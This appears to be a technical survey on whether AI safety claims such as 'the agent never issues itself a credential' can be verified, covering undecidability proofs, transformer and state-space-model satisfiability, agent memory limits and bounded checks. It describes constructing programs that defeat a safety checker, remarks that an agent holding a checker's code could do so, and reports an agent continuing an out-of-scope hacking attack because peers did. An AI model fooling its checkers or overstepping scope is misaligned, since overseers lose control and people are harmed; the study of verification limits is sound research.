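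Pérez-Acle advises people who write rules for AI agents to ask for things that a finite record can establish, such as "calls the audit hook on input 0". This is sensible for a fixed list of inputs, but it doesn't help with claims about every input, because "calls the audit hook on every input" has the same form as "answers every input" and is no easier to confirm.

### The Goldbach agent

The reductions use arbitrary programs p, but Pérez-Acle built a more concrete example, a program that misbehaves only if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. The program is therefore safe exactly when the conjecture is true.

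Pérez-Acle ran a version of this program for up to a million steps. It checked every even number up to 2,000,004 and passed every test. A similar program that looked for an exception to the false statement "every square is below one million" failed at step 1,001. The tests could therefore catch such a program if the counterexample came early enough. Mathematicians have checked Goldbach's conjecture up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding a counterexample, so the Goldbach agent would pass a much longer test too.

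Seeing exactly what a system computes is not always enough to tell whether it is safe, although people often hope it would be. The code of the Goldbach agent is a few lines long and anyone can understand it, but we still can't tell whether the agent is safe, because a certificate of its safety would be a proof of Goldbach's conjecture.

### An agent that looks for its own safety certificate

Suppose a checker takes a program and a proposed certificate of its safety, always stops, and either accepts or rejects the certificate. Suppose it is also sound, meaning it never accepts a certificate for an unsafe program. Pérez-Acle shows how to use any such checker to write a safe program for which the checker rejects every certificate.

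Call the program q. It goes through all possible certificates in order and runs the checker on each one, together with q's own text. If the checker ever accepts, q issues itself a credential. (A program can always obtain a copy of its own text, by a theorem of Kleene's.)

If the checker accepted any certificate for q, then q would find that certificate and misbehave, and the checker would have certified an unsafe program. A sound checker never certifies an unsafe program, so q searches forever and never issues itself a credential. This means q is safe, but the checker accepts no certificate for it.

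The code of q consists of the checker's code and a fixed amount of extra code for the search. A sound checker of n bits therefore misses a safe program of n bits plus a constant. When Pérez-Acle tried this on four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, the extra code was 938 to 949 characters long, so q was at least three times as long as the checker. For a realistic verification tool with many thousands of lines of code, q would be only slightly longer than the checker.

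We could add q to the checker as a special case, but the new checker would miss a different safe program. Every sound checker misses infinitely many safe programs. If it missed only finitely many, we could add them all as special cases, and safety would be confirmable.

Anyone who knows that the checker is sound can follow the argument above and conclude that q is safe, even though the checker will never certify it.

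### One system at a time

Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, takes the result of Alfonseca and colleagues as part of a proof that nobody can completely contain a superintelligent system. The trouble with this is that undecidability applies to infinite families of questions. For one fixed system, "does it ever issue itself a credential, on any input?" has a single answer. Consider a program that prints "yes" and another that prints "no". One of them is correct, so the question is decidable in the technical sense. (This is no help to anyone who doesn't know which of the two to believe.)

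*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, makes much the same objection. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which argues that powerful AI systems are uncontainable, says that the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues works only for arbitrary programs.

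A procedure that fails on some programs may still succeed on most of the programs people give it. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes that every attempt at a halting algorithm fails in infinitely many cases but may still answer others correctly. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions on a simple machine, and sound methods settled the safety of 98.2% of them. Such short programs provide little evidence about AI systems, but his experiments suggest that hard cases are rare unless somebody deliberately writes one.

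Alfonseca and colleagues discuss the busy beaver problem, which illustrates the difference between one case and all cases. It asks which Turing machine (a simple abstract computer) with n states writes the most symbols before halting, when it starts on a blank tape. No algorithm solves this for every n, but each n has an answer, and the algorithms that find the answers have to become more complex without limit as n grows. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, about 40 five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge completed the proofs.

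Alfonseca and colleagues answer the objection about arbitrary programs by assuming that a superintelligent system could simulate any program and might receive any program as part of its input. Predicting this one system would then mean predicting every program. An assumption like this can make a question about one system undecidable. For example, an agent might run whatever program it is given and issue itself a credential when the program stops. No procedure can decide, for each possible input, whether this agent will misbehave. But the never-claim covers all inputs at once, and it is obviously false for this agent, which will issue itself a credential if it is given a program that stops immediately.

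The ability to simulate every program also doesn't by itself make a system unpredictable in the way that matters here. An interpreter without access to the credential tool can run any program, and it will never issue itself a credential. The problem arises only when arbitrary computations can determine whether the system takes the forbidden action. CSER argues that engineers could build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines. It also points out that a person with pencil and paper could carry out any program, but that people have reasons for choosing which ones to carry out.

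Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that a system able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would be too general to be one of the restricted kinds of program that formal verification can handle. They may be right, but this is a prediction about engineering and does not follow from the halting problem. CSER accepts that complex programs can be unpredictable in practice and considers this a serious source of risk.

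### When a true claim has no proof

Undecidability doesn't apply to a single system, but the system may be safe even though no proof of its safety exists in the theory we are using.

To see how, take the program q and suppose the checker accepts a certificate only if it is a proof from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, that the program never issues itself a credential. Then q is searching for a ZFC proof of its own safety. If it found one, it would issue itself a credential, and the steps of that run could be written out as a ZFC proof that it did. ZFC would then prove both that q issues itself a credential and that it never does. So if ZFC is consistent, q is safe but ZFC can't prove it.

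This is a version of Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. If we believe that ZFC is consistent, we can conclude that q is safe, but ZFC can't prove that q is safe because a consistent ZFC can't prove its own consistency. If we add "ZFC is consistent" as an axiom, we can prove that q is safe, but there will be another safe program whose safety the larger theory can't prove.

If a theory can verify any finite computation but can neither prove nor refute a never-claim, then the claim is true, because any violation would provide a refutation. But we can use this argument only if we know that the theory can't settle the claim, and usually we don't. For instance, nobody knows whether Goldbach's conjecture has a proof in ZFC.

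We designed q to defeat a particular theory, and there is no obvious reason for a real AI system to be safe but unprovably so in a similar way. A more likely problem is that a proof exists but is far too long or obscure for anyone to find. The theorems in this section don't establish how often that happens.

### Building systems that come with a proof

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no procedure can assess every system, and conclude that developers should stop trying to assess arbitrary ones. They propose building new systems only from a finite set of models and operations with proven properties. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, each with a proof that follows the steps of its construction.

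One of their designs uses a filter. Suppose a model always halts, and we have a computable "judge" function that returns "acceptable" or "unacceptable" for any input and output. The system runs the judge on each output before releasing it. If the judge rejects the output, the system releases a substitute that the judge accepts. The whole system then gives only acceptable outputs, on inputs of any length, and the proof doesn't require us to understand the model.

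We can protect the toy agent in the same way, by adding a line that substitutes ordinary work whenever the agent is about to issue a credential. The never-claim is then true and easy to prove, even if we don't know how the counter works. So an unbounded claim about a single system can have a very simple proof if the developer designs the system with the proof in mind.

Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the hard part is defining the judge. A filter that blocks credentials, for example, would not stop a system from flattering an administrator. They also warn that a guarantee about single outputs may not hold when a model runs in a loop as an agent. The loop may never end, and outputs that the judge approved individually could be unacceptable in combination. They therefore want every system to reach a final state within a limited number of steps, for instance by using a counter that shuts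 it down.

The title of the paper's journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025), overstates the result. Consider an agent that, given a number n, runs p on w for n steps, issues itself a credential if p has halted by then, and stops. This agent halts on every input, yet it is safe exactly when p runs forever. So the never-claim is undecidable even for agents that always halt. Melo and colleagues obtain decidability by also fixing the input length at L bits, which leaves 2ᴸ inputs to check.

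Pérez-Acle describes more generally what a gatekeeper can still guarantee. Let P be the set of all safe programs, and let O be the set of safe programs that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. The gatekeeper needs a set A of programs to admit such that

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

which means that A includes every program in O and no unsafe program. If there is a decidable set A like this, the gatekeeper can give a verdict on every program. If there is only a confirmable one, the gatekeeper can still admit everything in O and nothing unsafe, but may have to keep some other programs waiting forever. Without a confirmable A, no gatekeeper can do the job.

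This "admission theorem" follows almost directly from the definitions, but it is useful because it shows that the question to ask is how large O has to be. If the gatekeeper must admit every safe program, A has to equal P, which is impossible for the never-claim. But the gatekeeper can recognise the programs in O by reading their text if O contains only programs that load a number and return it.

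Software engineers already work this way. The verifier for eBPF programs, which extend the core of an operating system, admits only programs that it can prove safe. In proof-carrying code, each program must come with a proof that it is safe. Both methods reject some safe programs, and a crude rule may reject many. Pérez-Acle tested the rule "admit only models that contain no forbidden operation anywhere" on very small finite models. It admitted 71.9% of the safe models with three states and 47.3% of those with five. An exact method exists for finite models, so the rule rejected safe models because it is crude, not because the problem is undecidable.

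### Is verifiably safe general AI impossible?

Gumbau Mezquita argues that a system cannot be both general and verifiably safe. In his view, a general AI must be able to carry out any computation, so Rice's theorem rules out verifying its behaviour over unlimited inputs. He also argues that considering only finite hardware doesn't help, because of a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem states that no procedure can list exactly the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. The quantifiers in these sentences range over the elements of a structure, such as the memory cells and time steps of a computer. The proof is another reduction from the halting problem. For any program, one can write a sentence that describes a complete run ending in a halt. This sentence is true in some finite structure exactly when the program halts, so its negation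 is true in every finite structure exactly when the program runs forever.

Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search can decide the question for any one finite structure. He thinks this isn't enough, because a system that modifies itself could change its configuration, and the guarantee would have to hold for whichever configuration came next.

A guarantee about a system that modifies itself has to cover only the configurations the system can reach. These depend on its code and inputs, and need not include every finite structure. If the system's memory has a fixed size, it can reach only finitely many configurations. Even for guarantees about all finite structures, Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out only a procedure that works for every sentence, so a particular sentence may still be provable. For example, "Every queue has a last person" is true of all finite queues, though not of infinite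 ones, and it is easy to prove.

Gumbau Mezquita also makes the more modest point that even one finite structure may take impossibly long to check in the worst case. This is correct, so the fact that real computers are finite is little comfort.

His result about self-modification has a similar gap. Let Φ be a rule that turns each program into its successor. He proves that, under certain conditions on Φ, no procedure can decide for every program whether the program and its successor are either both safe or both unsafe. He infers that unless a system's behaviour eventually stops changing, we cannot certify that it will stay safe.

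A small example shows that this doesn't follow. Suppose programs answer with whole numbers, and call a program safe if it always answers and never answers 0. Let Φ add 2 to every even answer and replace every odd answer with 0. This rule meets all of his conditions. In particular, it can make a safe program unsafe, since a program that always answers 1 has a successor that always answers 0. But if a system starts by always answering 2, its successors always answer 4, then 6, then 8, and so on. Its behaviour changes at every step, yet we can easily prove that it will be safe forever.

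Gumbau Mezquita could reply that a system that counts in twos is not general, since he takes generality to include unrestricted self-modification. The disagreement is then mostly about what "unrestricted" means. If a system can turn itself into any program, including one that issues credentials, there may be no true never-claim to verify. If it can rewrite everything except a filter on its actions, it can still carry out any computation, and the filter still makes the never-claim provable, as long as the system cannot alter or bypass it. He regards protective measures like this as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness, but many developers would probably be happy to make them.

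He also proves that for any verifier that checks a system's behaviour on only finitely many inputs at each stage, there is a sequence of systems that each pass but misbehave on some unchecked input. The toy agent, which passes every test of fewer than 1,000 tokens, shows how easily this can happen. But the theorem doesn't apply to a verifier that reads the code. Someone who sees in the code that the repaired agent's counter sticks at 999 has learned something about infinitely many inputs.

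For similar reasons, his argument that only another general AI could supervise a general AI is unconvincing. If the supervised system has to supply a proof of its safety, a simple program can check the proof.

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) interprets worst-case results of this kind more cautiously. He says they count against a general procedure for certifying alignment in open-ended use, but don't make every restricted system hard to verify. This seems right, and it matters in practice when a system can modify itself. If a reviewer has to approve the system's changes to its own code and sets no limits on what it may propose, the reviewer will sometimes have to reject a harmless change for lack of a proof or accept a change without one.

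## Do the undecidability results apply to transformers and to agents built on them?

The proofs in the last section used arbitrary programs. A language model is a much more restricted program, a neural network called a transformer that puts every input through the same fixed sequence of arithmetic. The undecidability results can still apply to transformers, but only if something besides the input can grow without limit, such as the precision of the arithmetic or the memory available to the system.

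### Does this transformer accept any input?

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies encoders, which are transformers that read a whole input at once and return a single number rather than text. A spam filter might work this way. An encoder accepts an input if it returns 1, and the problem is to decide whether a given encoder accepts any input at all. If accepting stands for doing something forbidden, then "this encoder accepts no input" is a never-claim. An encoder always finishes, so the claim quantifies over all inputs but not over time.

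A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and combines it with a positional encoding, which indicates the token's place in the input. Attention heads then move information between positions by giving every position a score and averaging the positions' contents, weighted by score. Softmax attention gives every position some weight, while hardmax attention gives all the weight to the highest-scoring position, or splits it equally among positions that tie for the highest score.

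Sälzer and colleagues prove that no procedure can answer the question for every encoder with hardmax attention and a sufficiently expressive positional encoding. Their proof reduces a tiling problem to this question. The tiling problem consists of a finite set of tile types, rules about which tiles may go side by side and which may go below which, and a required first and last tile. The task is to decide whether the tiles can fill a triangle of some size, with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on. This task is undecidable because the rules can make each row encode a program's memory at one step and follow from the row above. A finished triangle then exists exactly when the program halts.

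The input to the encoder is a triangle of tiles written out row by row. For a tile in row r, the tile below it comes r places later, so an attention head can find it if the row number is available. The positional encoding supplies each position i and the sum 1 + 2 + ... + i. These sums mark where the rows end, and the first two layers use them to work out the row and column of every tile. In the third layer, three heads fetch the previous tile, the next tile and the tile below, and the layer checks the rules. The fourth layer combines the results, so the encoder accepts every correct triangle and rejects all other inputs.

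This encoder checks a record of the program's run, which it must be given as input, and doesn't run the program itself. So a model can make a single pass, always stop, and still belong to a family for which claims that a model never does something are undecidable. The unbounded work is in searching for an input that the model would accept.

### Which assumption does the work?

The construction needs exact positions for inputs of every length, but it doesn't need infinitely precise numbers. Sälzer and colleagues show that the question stays undecidable at logarithmic precision, where an encoder reading n tokens may use a number of bits proportional to log n, so doubling the input length adds only a constant number of bits. This is enough precision because every number in the construction stays below some fixed power of n.

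If the number of bits is the same for every input, the question becomes decidable. Suppose that an encoder uses b-bit numbers, softmax or hardmax attention, and a positional encoding that repeats every p positions. If it accepts a very long input, we can cut out some stretch without changing the output. The length of the stretch is a multiple of p, so the tokens after it keep their old encodings, and the b-bit arithmetic is too coarse to register that anything has gone. By cutting repeatedly, Sälzer and colleagues show that an encoder that accepts anything accepts an input of length at most

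2^poly(|T|)

where poly is a fixed polynomial and |T| adds up the size of the vocabulary, the numbers of layers and heads, the dimension of the vectors, p and b. Checking every input up to this length therefore settles the claim for all lengths.

They also consider encoders whose positional encoding need not be designed to repeat. The position number must still fit into b bits, so after about 2ᵇ positions it either starts again or stays at its largest value. The question is still decidable, but it is NEXPTIME-hard, so any procedure that always answers correctly must take exponential time on some encoders.

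Limiting the length of the input also makes the question decidable, for any encoder that a computer can run. The complexity depends on how we write the limit n. If we write n in unary, as a row of n strokes, the question is NP-complete for classes that include the hardmax encoders above. (A problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a machine can check quickly, and NP-complete if it is also as hard as anything in NP.) If we write n in binary, the question is NEXPTIME-complete. The number of inputs to try is the same either way, but complexity is measured relative to the length of the problem statement, and a limit of one million takes only 20 binary digits instead of a million strokes.

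Transformers in practice use softmax attention, and in 2024 it was unclear whether the undecidability proof would extend to it. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) reports that Sälzer and co-authors have since proved undecidability for two-layer softmax transformers with no positional encoding. Without positional encoding or masking (which stops a token from drawing on later ones), such a transformer can respond only to the proportions of the earlier tokens, not their order, so exact arithmetic on those proportions must be enough for undecidability. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) also reports undecidability for softmax transformers whose precision is finite but has no upper limit. Undecidability therefore seems to require precision that grows with the input, but not hardmax or positional encoding.

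Decidable questions about transformers can still be hard to answer, even for tiny models. *Checking Leakage Witnesses* considers the problem of verifying that no input up to a given length produces a forbidden output. This problem is co-NP-complete, so a single bad input disproves the claim, but there may be no short proof of it. The problem is this hard even for transformers with two attention layers, one head in each, and no other processing layers. Comparing behaviours can be harder still. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* shows that deciding whether two transformers accept the same inputs, of any length, is EXPSPACE-complete if every head picks out exactly one position. For a model that gives one answer per input, this is the counterpart of checking that it "acts the same whether or not anyone is observing".

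### State space models

State space models are an alternative to transformers that read one token at a time and summarise everything so far in a state of fixed size. When token xₜ arrives, each layer updates its state h by the rule

hₜ = gate(xₜ) · hₜ₋₁ + inc(xₜ)

so the token determines how much of the old state to keep and what to add. The toy agent's counter works in the same way. On "open", the gate is 1 and the increment is 1, and on "close" both are 0.

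Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, ask whether a given state space model accepts any input. Their undecidability proof uses Minsky machines, simple two-counter programs whose halting problem is undecidable. As in the tiling proof, the model only checks a record given as input, here of a supposed run of the machine. Each token names one step, such as "add one to the first counter". The model's first layer adds up these changes to find each counter's value, and the rest of the model checks that every step is legal.

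The table compares the two architectures. The column for state space models covers models in which each coordinate of the state has its own gate.

| Restriction | Transformer encoders | State space models |
|---|---|---|
| None | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Logarithmic precision | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| At most n tokens, n in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| At most n tokens, n in binary | NEXPTIME-complete | In NEXPTIME, PSPACE-hard |
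| Constant number of bits | In NEXPTIME if positions repeat, NEXPTIME-hard for arbitrary encodings | PSPACE-complete |

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and most researchers believe it is smaller than NEXPTIME. The question is probably easier for state space models with a constant number of bits because the whole state fits into a fixed amount of memory. A search for a bad input can store the current state and discard the tokens that led to it.

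Whether the never-claim is true of the toy agent can depend on a single bit. If the agent's counter has nine bits and sticks at its largest value, 511, it can never reach 1,000 and the claim is true. With ten bits, the largest value is 1,023, so the counter can reach 1,000 and the claim is false.

### A theorem about alignment, and an exception

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, applies results of this kind to alignment properties, and Großmann cites the paper in arguing that alignment is not solvable. Agarwal's first theorem is that deciding whether a system has a given non-trivial alignment property is NP-hard for feed-forward networks, which process the input in a single pass without loops, and undecidable for Turing-complete systems, which can carry out any program. The undecidability result follows from Rice's theorem.

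Agarwal then notes that deployed language models with fixed context windows and finite precision are not Turing-complete in the sense that Rice's theorem requires, an exception that Großmann doesn't repeat. For these models only the NP-hardness remains, which is a much weaker obstacle. Agarwal names two tools, Reluplex and Marabou, that always give the right answer for certain simple properties of bounded networks, although they may take exponential time.

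The second theorem in *No Certificate for Alignment* states that no sound polynomial-time verifier can certify every aligned system, because such a verifier can examine only finitely many inputs. Agarwal's example is a classifier that takes a number between 0 and 1, outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold θ, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. An aligned classifier with θ = 0.04 and a misaligned one with θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so tests on other inputs can't tell them apart.

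But a single test at 0.05 separates those two and correctly classifies every other threshold except θ = 0.05. Agarwal avoids this problem in the general bound by choosing the boundary of alignment after the verifier has chosen its tests, but a real verifier would presumably know what it was testing for. Like Gumbau Mezquita's theorem about finite tests, the bound doesn't apply to a verifier that reads the code, even though Agarwal defines a verifier as receiving the system itself.

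### A fixed window makes a finite machine

The models discussed so far read an input and give one answer. Language models generate text one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that verifying a single pass of a feed-forward network only four units wide is NP-complete, but that such networks become Turing-complete when their output is fed back as their next input. Only four numbers pass from one round to the next, so the unlimited memory has to be stored in their digits.

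A language model's loop has a different limit, the context window, which is the text the model can take into account when it picks the next token. If the window holds s tokens from a vocabulary of V, the number of possible windows is finite, with Vˢ possibilities when the window is full. If the model always picks its most likely token, each window determines the next. Some window must therefore eventually recur, and the model then repeats the same cycle forever.

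*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) points out that a machine like this is a finite automaton. In principle, we can therefore settle every claim about a single run, including claims that waiting alone could neither confirm nor refute. For example, to find out whether the model eventually stops acquiring resources for good, we can run it until a window recurs and check whether the cycle contains any acquisitions. This conclusion still holds with new user tokens and random choices. They give each window more possible successors, but the windows and the steps between them still form a finite graph that a procedure can search. With a realistic vocabulary and window size, however, the graph would be too large to search in practice.

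This argument needs only a fixed context window, whatever the precision of the model's arithmetic. A fixed window has finitely many possible contents, so the model is equivalent to a finite table that lists the next token for each.

When the window fills up, some systems have the model write a summary and continue from that. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) analyse this arrangement in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*. With summaries, the window has to hold only the information needed to continue the computation, which can be much less than a record of every step. In one of their experiments, small transformers with summaries reliably solved very hard Sudokus, while models of the same size without summaries failed beyond a certain length. Summaries can make runs far longer, but the system is still a finite automaton as long as each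 summary fits into the same fixed window and nothing else is carried over.

### What if the window can grow?

In 2021, Jorge Pérez, Pablo Barceló and Javier Marinkovic proved that transformers which read an input and then write an output are Turing-complete, meaning they can simulate any program. Their proof requires the transformer to compute with more precise numbers as the input gets longer. Sälzer and colleagues restricted their study to encoders partly because it is easy to see that nearly every verification question about these more powerful transformers is undecidable.

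*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) removes the need for growing precision. It fixes the number of parameters and the number of bits in each, and lets only the window grow. The window acts as a queue. At each step the transformer reads the oldest token, which then drops out, and writes a new one at the other end. By repeatedly cycling the contents of its memory through the queue, the transformer can simulate any program. Li and Wang prove that a window of length proportional to s(n) lets it solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to s(n), where n is the length of the input. So fixed precision makes the never-claim decidable for an encoder that reads its input once, but not for a model that can write and reread unlimited text.

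Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*. They prove that no single transformer with fixed precision is Turing-complete, even if it can write out reasoning of any length. Such a transformer cannot even compute every sum of the form 1 + 1 + ... + 1. Each number of ones gives a different value, but rounding makes the positional encoding repeat and turns small attention weights into zero, so the model eventually gives the same answer for long sums of different lengths.

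The two results are compatible because they hold different things fixed. Li and Wang use hardmax attention and adjust the positional encoding, by an explicit formula, each time the window gets longer. Qiao and colleagues keep the entire model fixed. Many earlier papers change even more than Li and Wang do, using a new transformer for each limit on input length. Qiao and colleagues credit Cui, Wei and He with pointing out this limitation in *Position* (2026).

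A claim that a model will never do something can be undecidable even if the model isn't Turing-complete. The tiling proof shows undecidability for encoders that can't run arbitrary programs, since they always stop after one pass.

Rounding is also unlikely to be the limiting factor in practical systems. Brösamle and Eckstein write each position in binary, one digit per coordinate, so a hundred coordinates are enough to distinguish 2¹⁰⁰ positions. They estimate that a common 16-bit number format is enough for their constructions up to windows of around 10³⁸ tokens, if the model becomes slightly deeper and wider as the window grows. These results show only that suitable weights exist, and training might never find them.

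### Memory outside the model

An agent can have unlimited memory even if its context window is small and fixed. Schuurmans showed this by connecting an existing language model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to a memory it could read and write. With a fixed set of prompts and no changes to the model's weights, the combined system exactly simulated a universal Turing machine, which can run any program stored in its memory.

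In the earlier result, the software around the model may have done part of the computation. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) describes that result as weaker because it needed outside software to parse the text passing between model and memory. The paper shows that letting a model continue its own output can be enough for universal computation.

Qiao and colleagues address the same objection with a design closer to current agents. One transformer decides what to do next, another does it, and simple tools copy text into and out of a memory. Each time the agent repeats this cycle, it carries out one step of the program it is simulating. The tools are the same for every program, and the transformers' precision doesn't depend on the input's length. Such agents are Turing-complete, although a single transformer with fixed precision isn't.

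They also tested a version of this on real models, using 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations each. On expressions with 30 operations, the agents were 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate than the same models answering in one go. On short expressions the agents were sometimes no better, or worse, because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. The agent based on GLM4.5-air got 83% of all the expressions right. An agent that makes mistakes at this rate could not faithfully simulate a long program by hand.

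An agent that can run code doesn't need its transformer to do the computation. It can give any program to a programming tool, which will run it without arithmetic mistakes, and wait for the result. If it also follows the instruction "run this program, and issue yourself a credential if it finishes", it becomes the agent from the last section, whose response no procedure can predict for every input. The limits on what the transformer can compute on its own then matter very little.

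### Where an agent can be unbounded

To argue that an agent is a finite automaton, we have to find every place it can write to and read back from, and show that each has a limited capacity. A limit on the context window covers only one of these places.

| Source | What would limit it | What happens without a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A maximum number of input tokens | "For all inputs" covers infinitely many cases |
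| Generated text | A maximum length, or a fixed window with nothing saved outside it | The model can use its own text as memory |
| Tool output | Limits on the size of results and on the tool's own time and memory | One call can carry out any computation, or never finish |
| Stored memory | A fixed storage quota | The agent can have infinitely many states |
| Weight updates | A fixed number of weights, each with a fixed number of bits | The model itself can become a growing memory |
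| Copies | A maximum number running at once | Each copy adds its own window and state |

These sources have different effects. A prompt of unlimited length doesn't affect decidability if the agent reads it through a fixed window and keeps no other record, since a finite automaton can read an endless stream without gaining states. Generated text counts as memory only if the agent can read it again. A tool can add memory that never appears in the conversation, as when a program fills a disk with intermediate results and returns one word.

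Weight updates are a form of self-modification, so a claim about the system again has to cover every model the updates can produce. If the number of weights and their precision are fixed, there are finitely many such models, but an analysis of today's weights provides no information about the others. The argument from finiteness fails completely only if successor models can grow.

Limiting each agent's memory does not limit the memory of the whole system if agents can start new copies without limit. A row of copies can serve as the memory of a Turing machine, with each copy storing one symbol and passing messages to its neighbours. Files can serve the same purpose more simply, and they also preserve information between sessions.

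Every physical computer has finite storage, so one can always name a limit. That limit is less certain to hold if the agent can change it, for instance by renting more storage or starting more copies. An analysis can also go wrong by treating an agent in isolation. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face. One agent recognised that the attack was out of scope but favoured continuing, giving "peers doing it" as one reason. Its behaviour depended partly on what other agents were doing, so a limit on its own window and files would not have been enough to show that the whole group was a finite automaton.

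## What does a limit on input length or running time buy, and what does it cost?

A developer may be able to limit all of these sources, or may decide to claim only that, on inputs of at most n tokens, the system issues itself no credential within its first T steps. Both quantifiers are then bounded, so the claim is decidable. We can run the system on each input for T steps and read the logs.

We can use the same logs to settle claims higher in the arithmetical hierarchy. "Eventually stops acquiring resources for good" is Π₃ when it covers all inputs and all times, but once x, t and u each have a limit, a computer can look up every combination in the logs. A bounded Π₃ claim therefore takes hardly more computation to check than a bounded Π₁ claim, although it may no longer be the claim anyone meant to make. To compare observed with unobserved behaviour, we need two runs per input. If the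 system flips a coin at each step, we need one run for each of the 2ᵀ possible sequences of flips.

A time limit of T steps is enough on its own if the system reads at most one token per step, because nothing after the first T tokens can affect those steps. A limit on input length is enough for transformer encoders, which always finish, but not for every system. For example, the agent that issues itself a credential if a program p halts ignores its input, so even a single run of it may never end.

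### Counting the prompts

Take a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and prompts of 1,000,000 tokens, which are realistic sizes for a current language model. The number of prompts is

200,000^1,000,000 = 10^(1,000,000 × log₁₀ 200,000) ≈ 10^5,301,030

Including all the shorter prompts would increase this by only about one part in 200,000.

A computer that had tested a billion billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have tried every six-token prompt and about 3% of the seven-token prompts. Lowering the limit to 1,000 tokens would still leave about 10^5,301 prompts to test.

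This rules out trying every prompt, but there may be a quicker way to reach the same answer. Reading the code was enough for the repaired toy agent, so we might hope for a checker that reads a program and quickly works out what it would do within the limit.

### A program that does the opposite of what the checker predicts

Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can do this quickly for every program. The theorem is about a single run on one fixed input, so the difficulty doesn't come from the number of prompts.

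Let D be a checker that takes a program and a time budget T. It always stops, and it correctly answers "permitted" if the program does nothing forbidden within T steps and "forbidden" otherwise. We can use D to write a program d that works as follows:

1. d obtains a copy of its own text.
2. d runs D on that text, with budget T.
3. If D answers "permitted", d issues itself a credential. If D answers "forbidden", d stops without doing anything.

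Suppose D answers early enough for d to act before step T. If the answer is "permitted", d issues itself a credential within the budget. If the answer is "forbidden", d never issues itself a credential. The answer is wrong in both cases, but D is always correct, so it can't answer that early.

If D takes longer than the budget of T steps, the contradiction disappears. D can then correctly answer "permitted", because d issues itself a credential only after step T, when the budget no longer covers it.

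To turn this into a bound, let t be the number of steps D takes on d, and let ℓ be the length of D's input in bits. Running D inside another program takes some extra work, so suppose that d needs c·g(t + ℓ) steps to prepare the input, run D and read the answer. Here g is a fixed polynomial and c depends only on D. If d needs at most c₀ more steps to act, then

c·g(t + ℓ) ≥ T − c₀

On an ordinary model of a computer, g can be linear, so t must be at least a fixed fraction of T when T is large. For example, if d takes ten steps for each step of D and the budget is a million steps, D needs about 100,000 steps.

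The program d is also short. Its text has to include the number T, but doubling T adds only one binary digit, so a limit of a trillion steps takes 40 bits. No always-correct checker can therefore run in time polynomial in the length of the program and the number of digits in T. The proof adapts the argument behind the time hierarchy theorem, the result that computers can solve more problems when they have more time.

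Pérez-Acle tried the construction on eight checkers, with budgets of 8, 16, 32 and so on up to 1,024 steps. One checker ran the program for the whole budget. It was right every time, at a cost of T + 1 steps. The other seven were wrong about their own version of d at every budget. One of them ran the program for half the budget, saw nothing forbidden and answered "permitted" after T/2 + 1 steps, and d misbehaved two steps later. The rest included a checker that searched the code for the forbidden instruction and one that flipped a coin. (The experiments were deterministic, so d could presumably reproduce the coin flip. A real coin would be right about half the time.)

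A corollary compares this kind of advance check with a sandbox, which runs the program for T steps and blocks the forbidden operation if it comes up. In the worst case, an advance check that is always right takes at least a fixed fraction of the computation that the sandbox takes. The sandbox has a further advantage when there are many possible inputs, because it has to handle only those the system actually receives.

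### What the budget theorem leaves open

The theorem applies only to checkers that give the right answer for every program. A checker that may answer "don't know", as the eBPF verifier in effect does, can be fast. The theorem also doesn't cover average running time, so a checker could be fast on nearly all programs and slow on a few.

Each checker has its own program d, and no single program defeats them all. The theorem therefore gives no lower bound on the time needed to check a particular system written without the checker in mind. But programs like d are easy to produce on purpose. Pérez-Acle's generator takes any checker's code and outputs a d of a few hundred characters. An agent that writes programs for a checker to approve could do the same if it had the checker's code.

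For many programs, a programmer can reduce the checker's work by supplying a short proof of what the program will do within T steps. Whether this could work for all programs is an open problem. If every correct verdict had a short proof that was quick to check, NP would contain every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time, and most researchers doubt that it does.

### Finite memory, and an enormous number of steps

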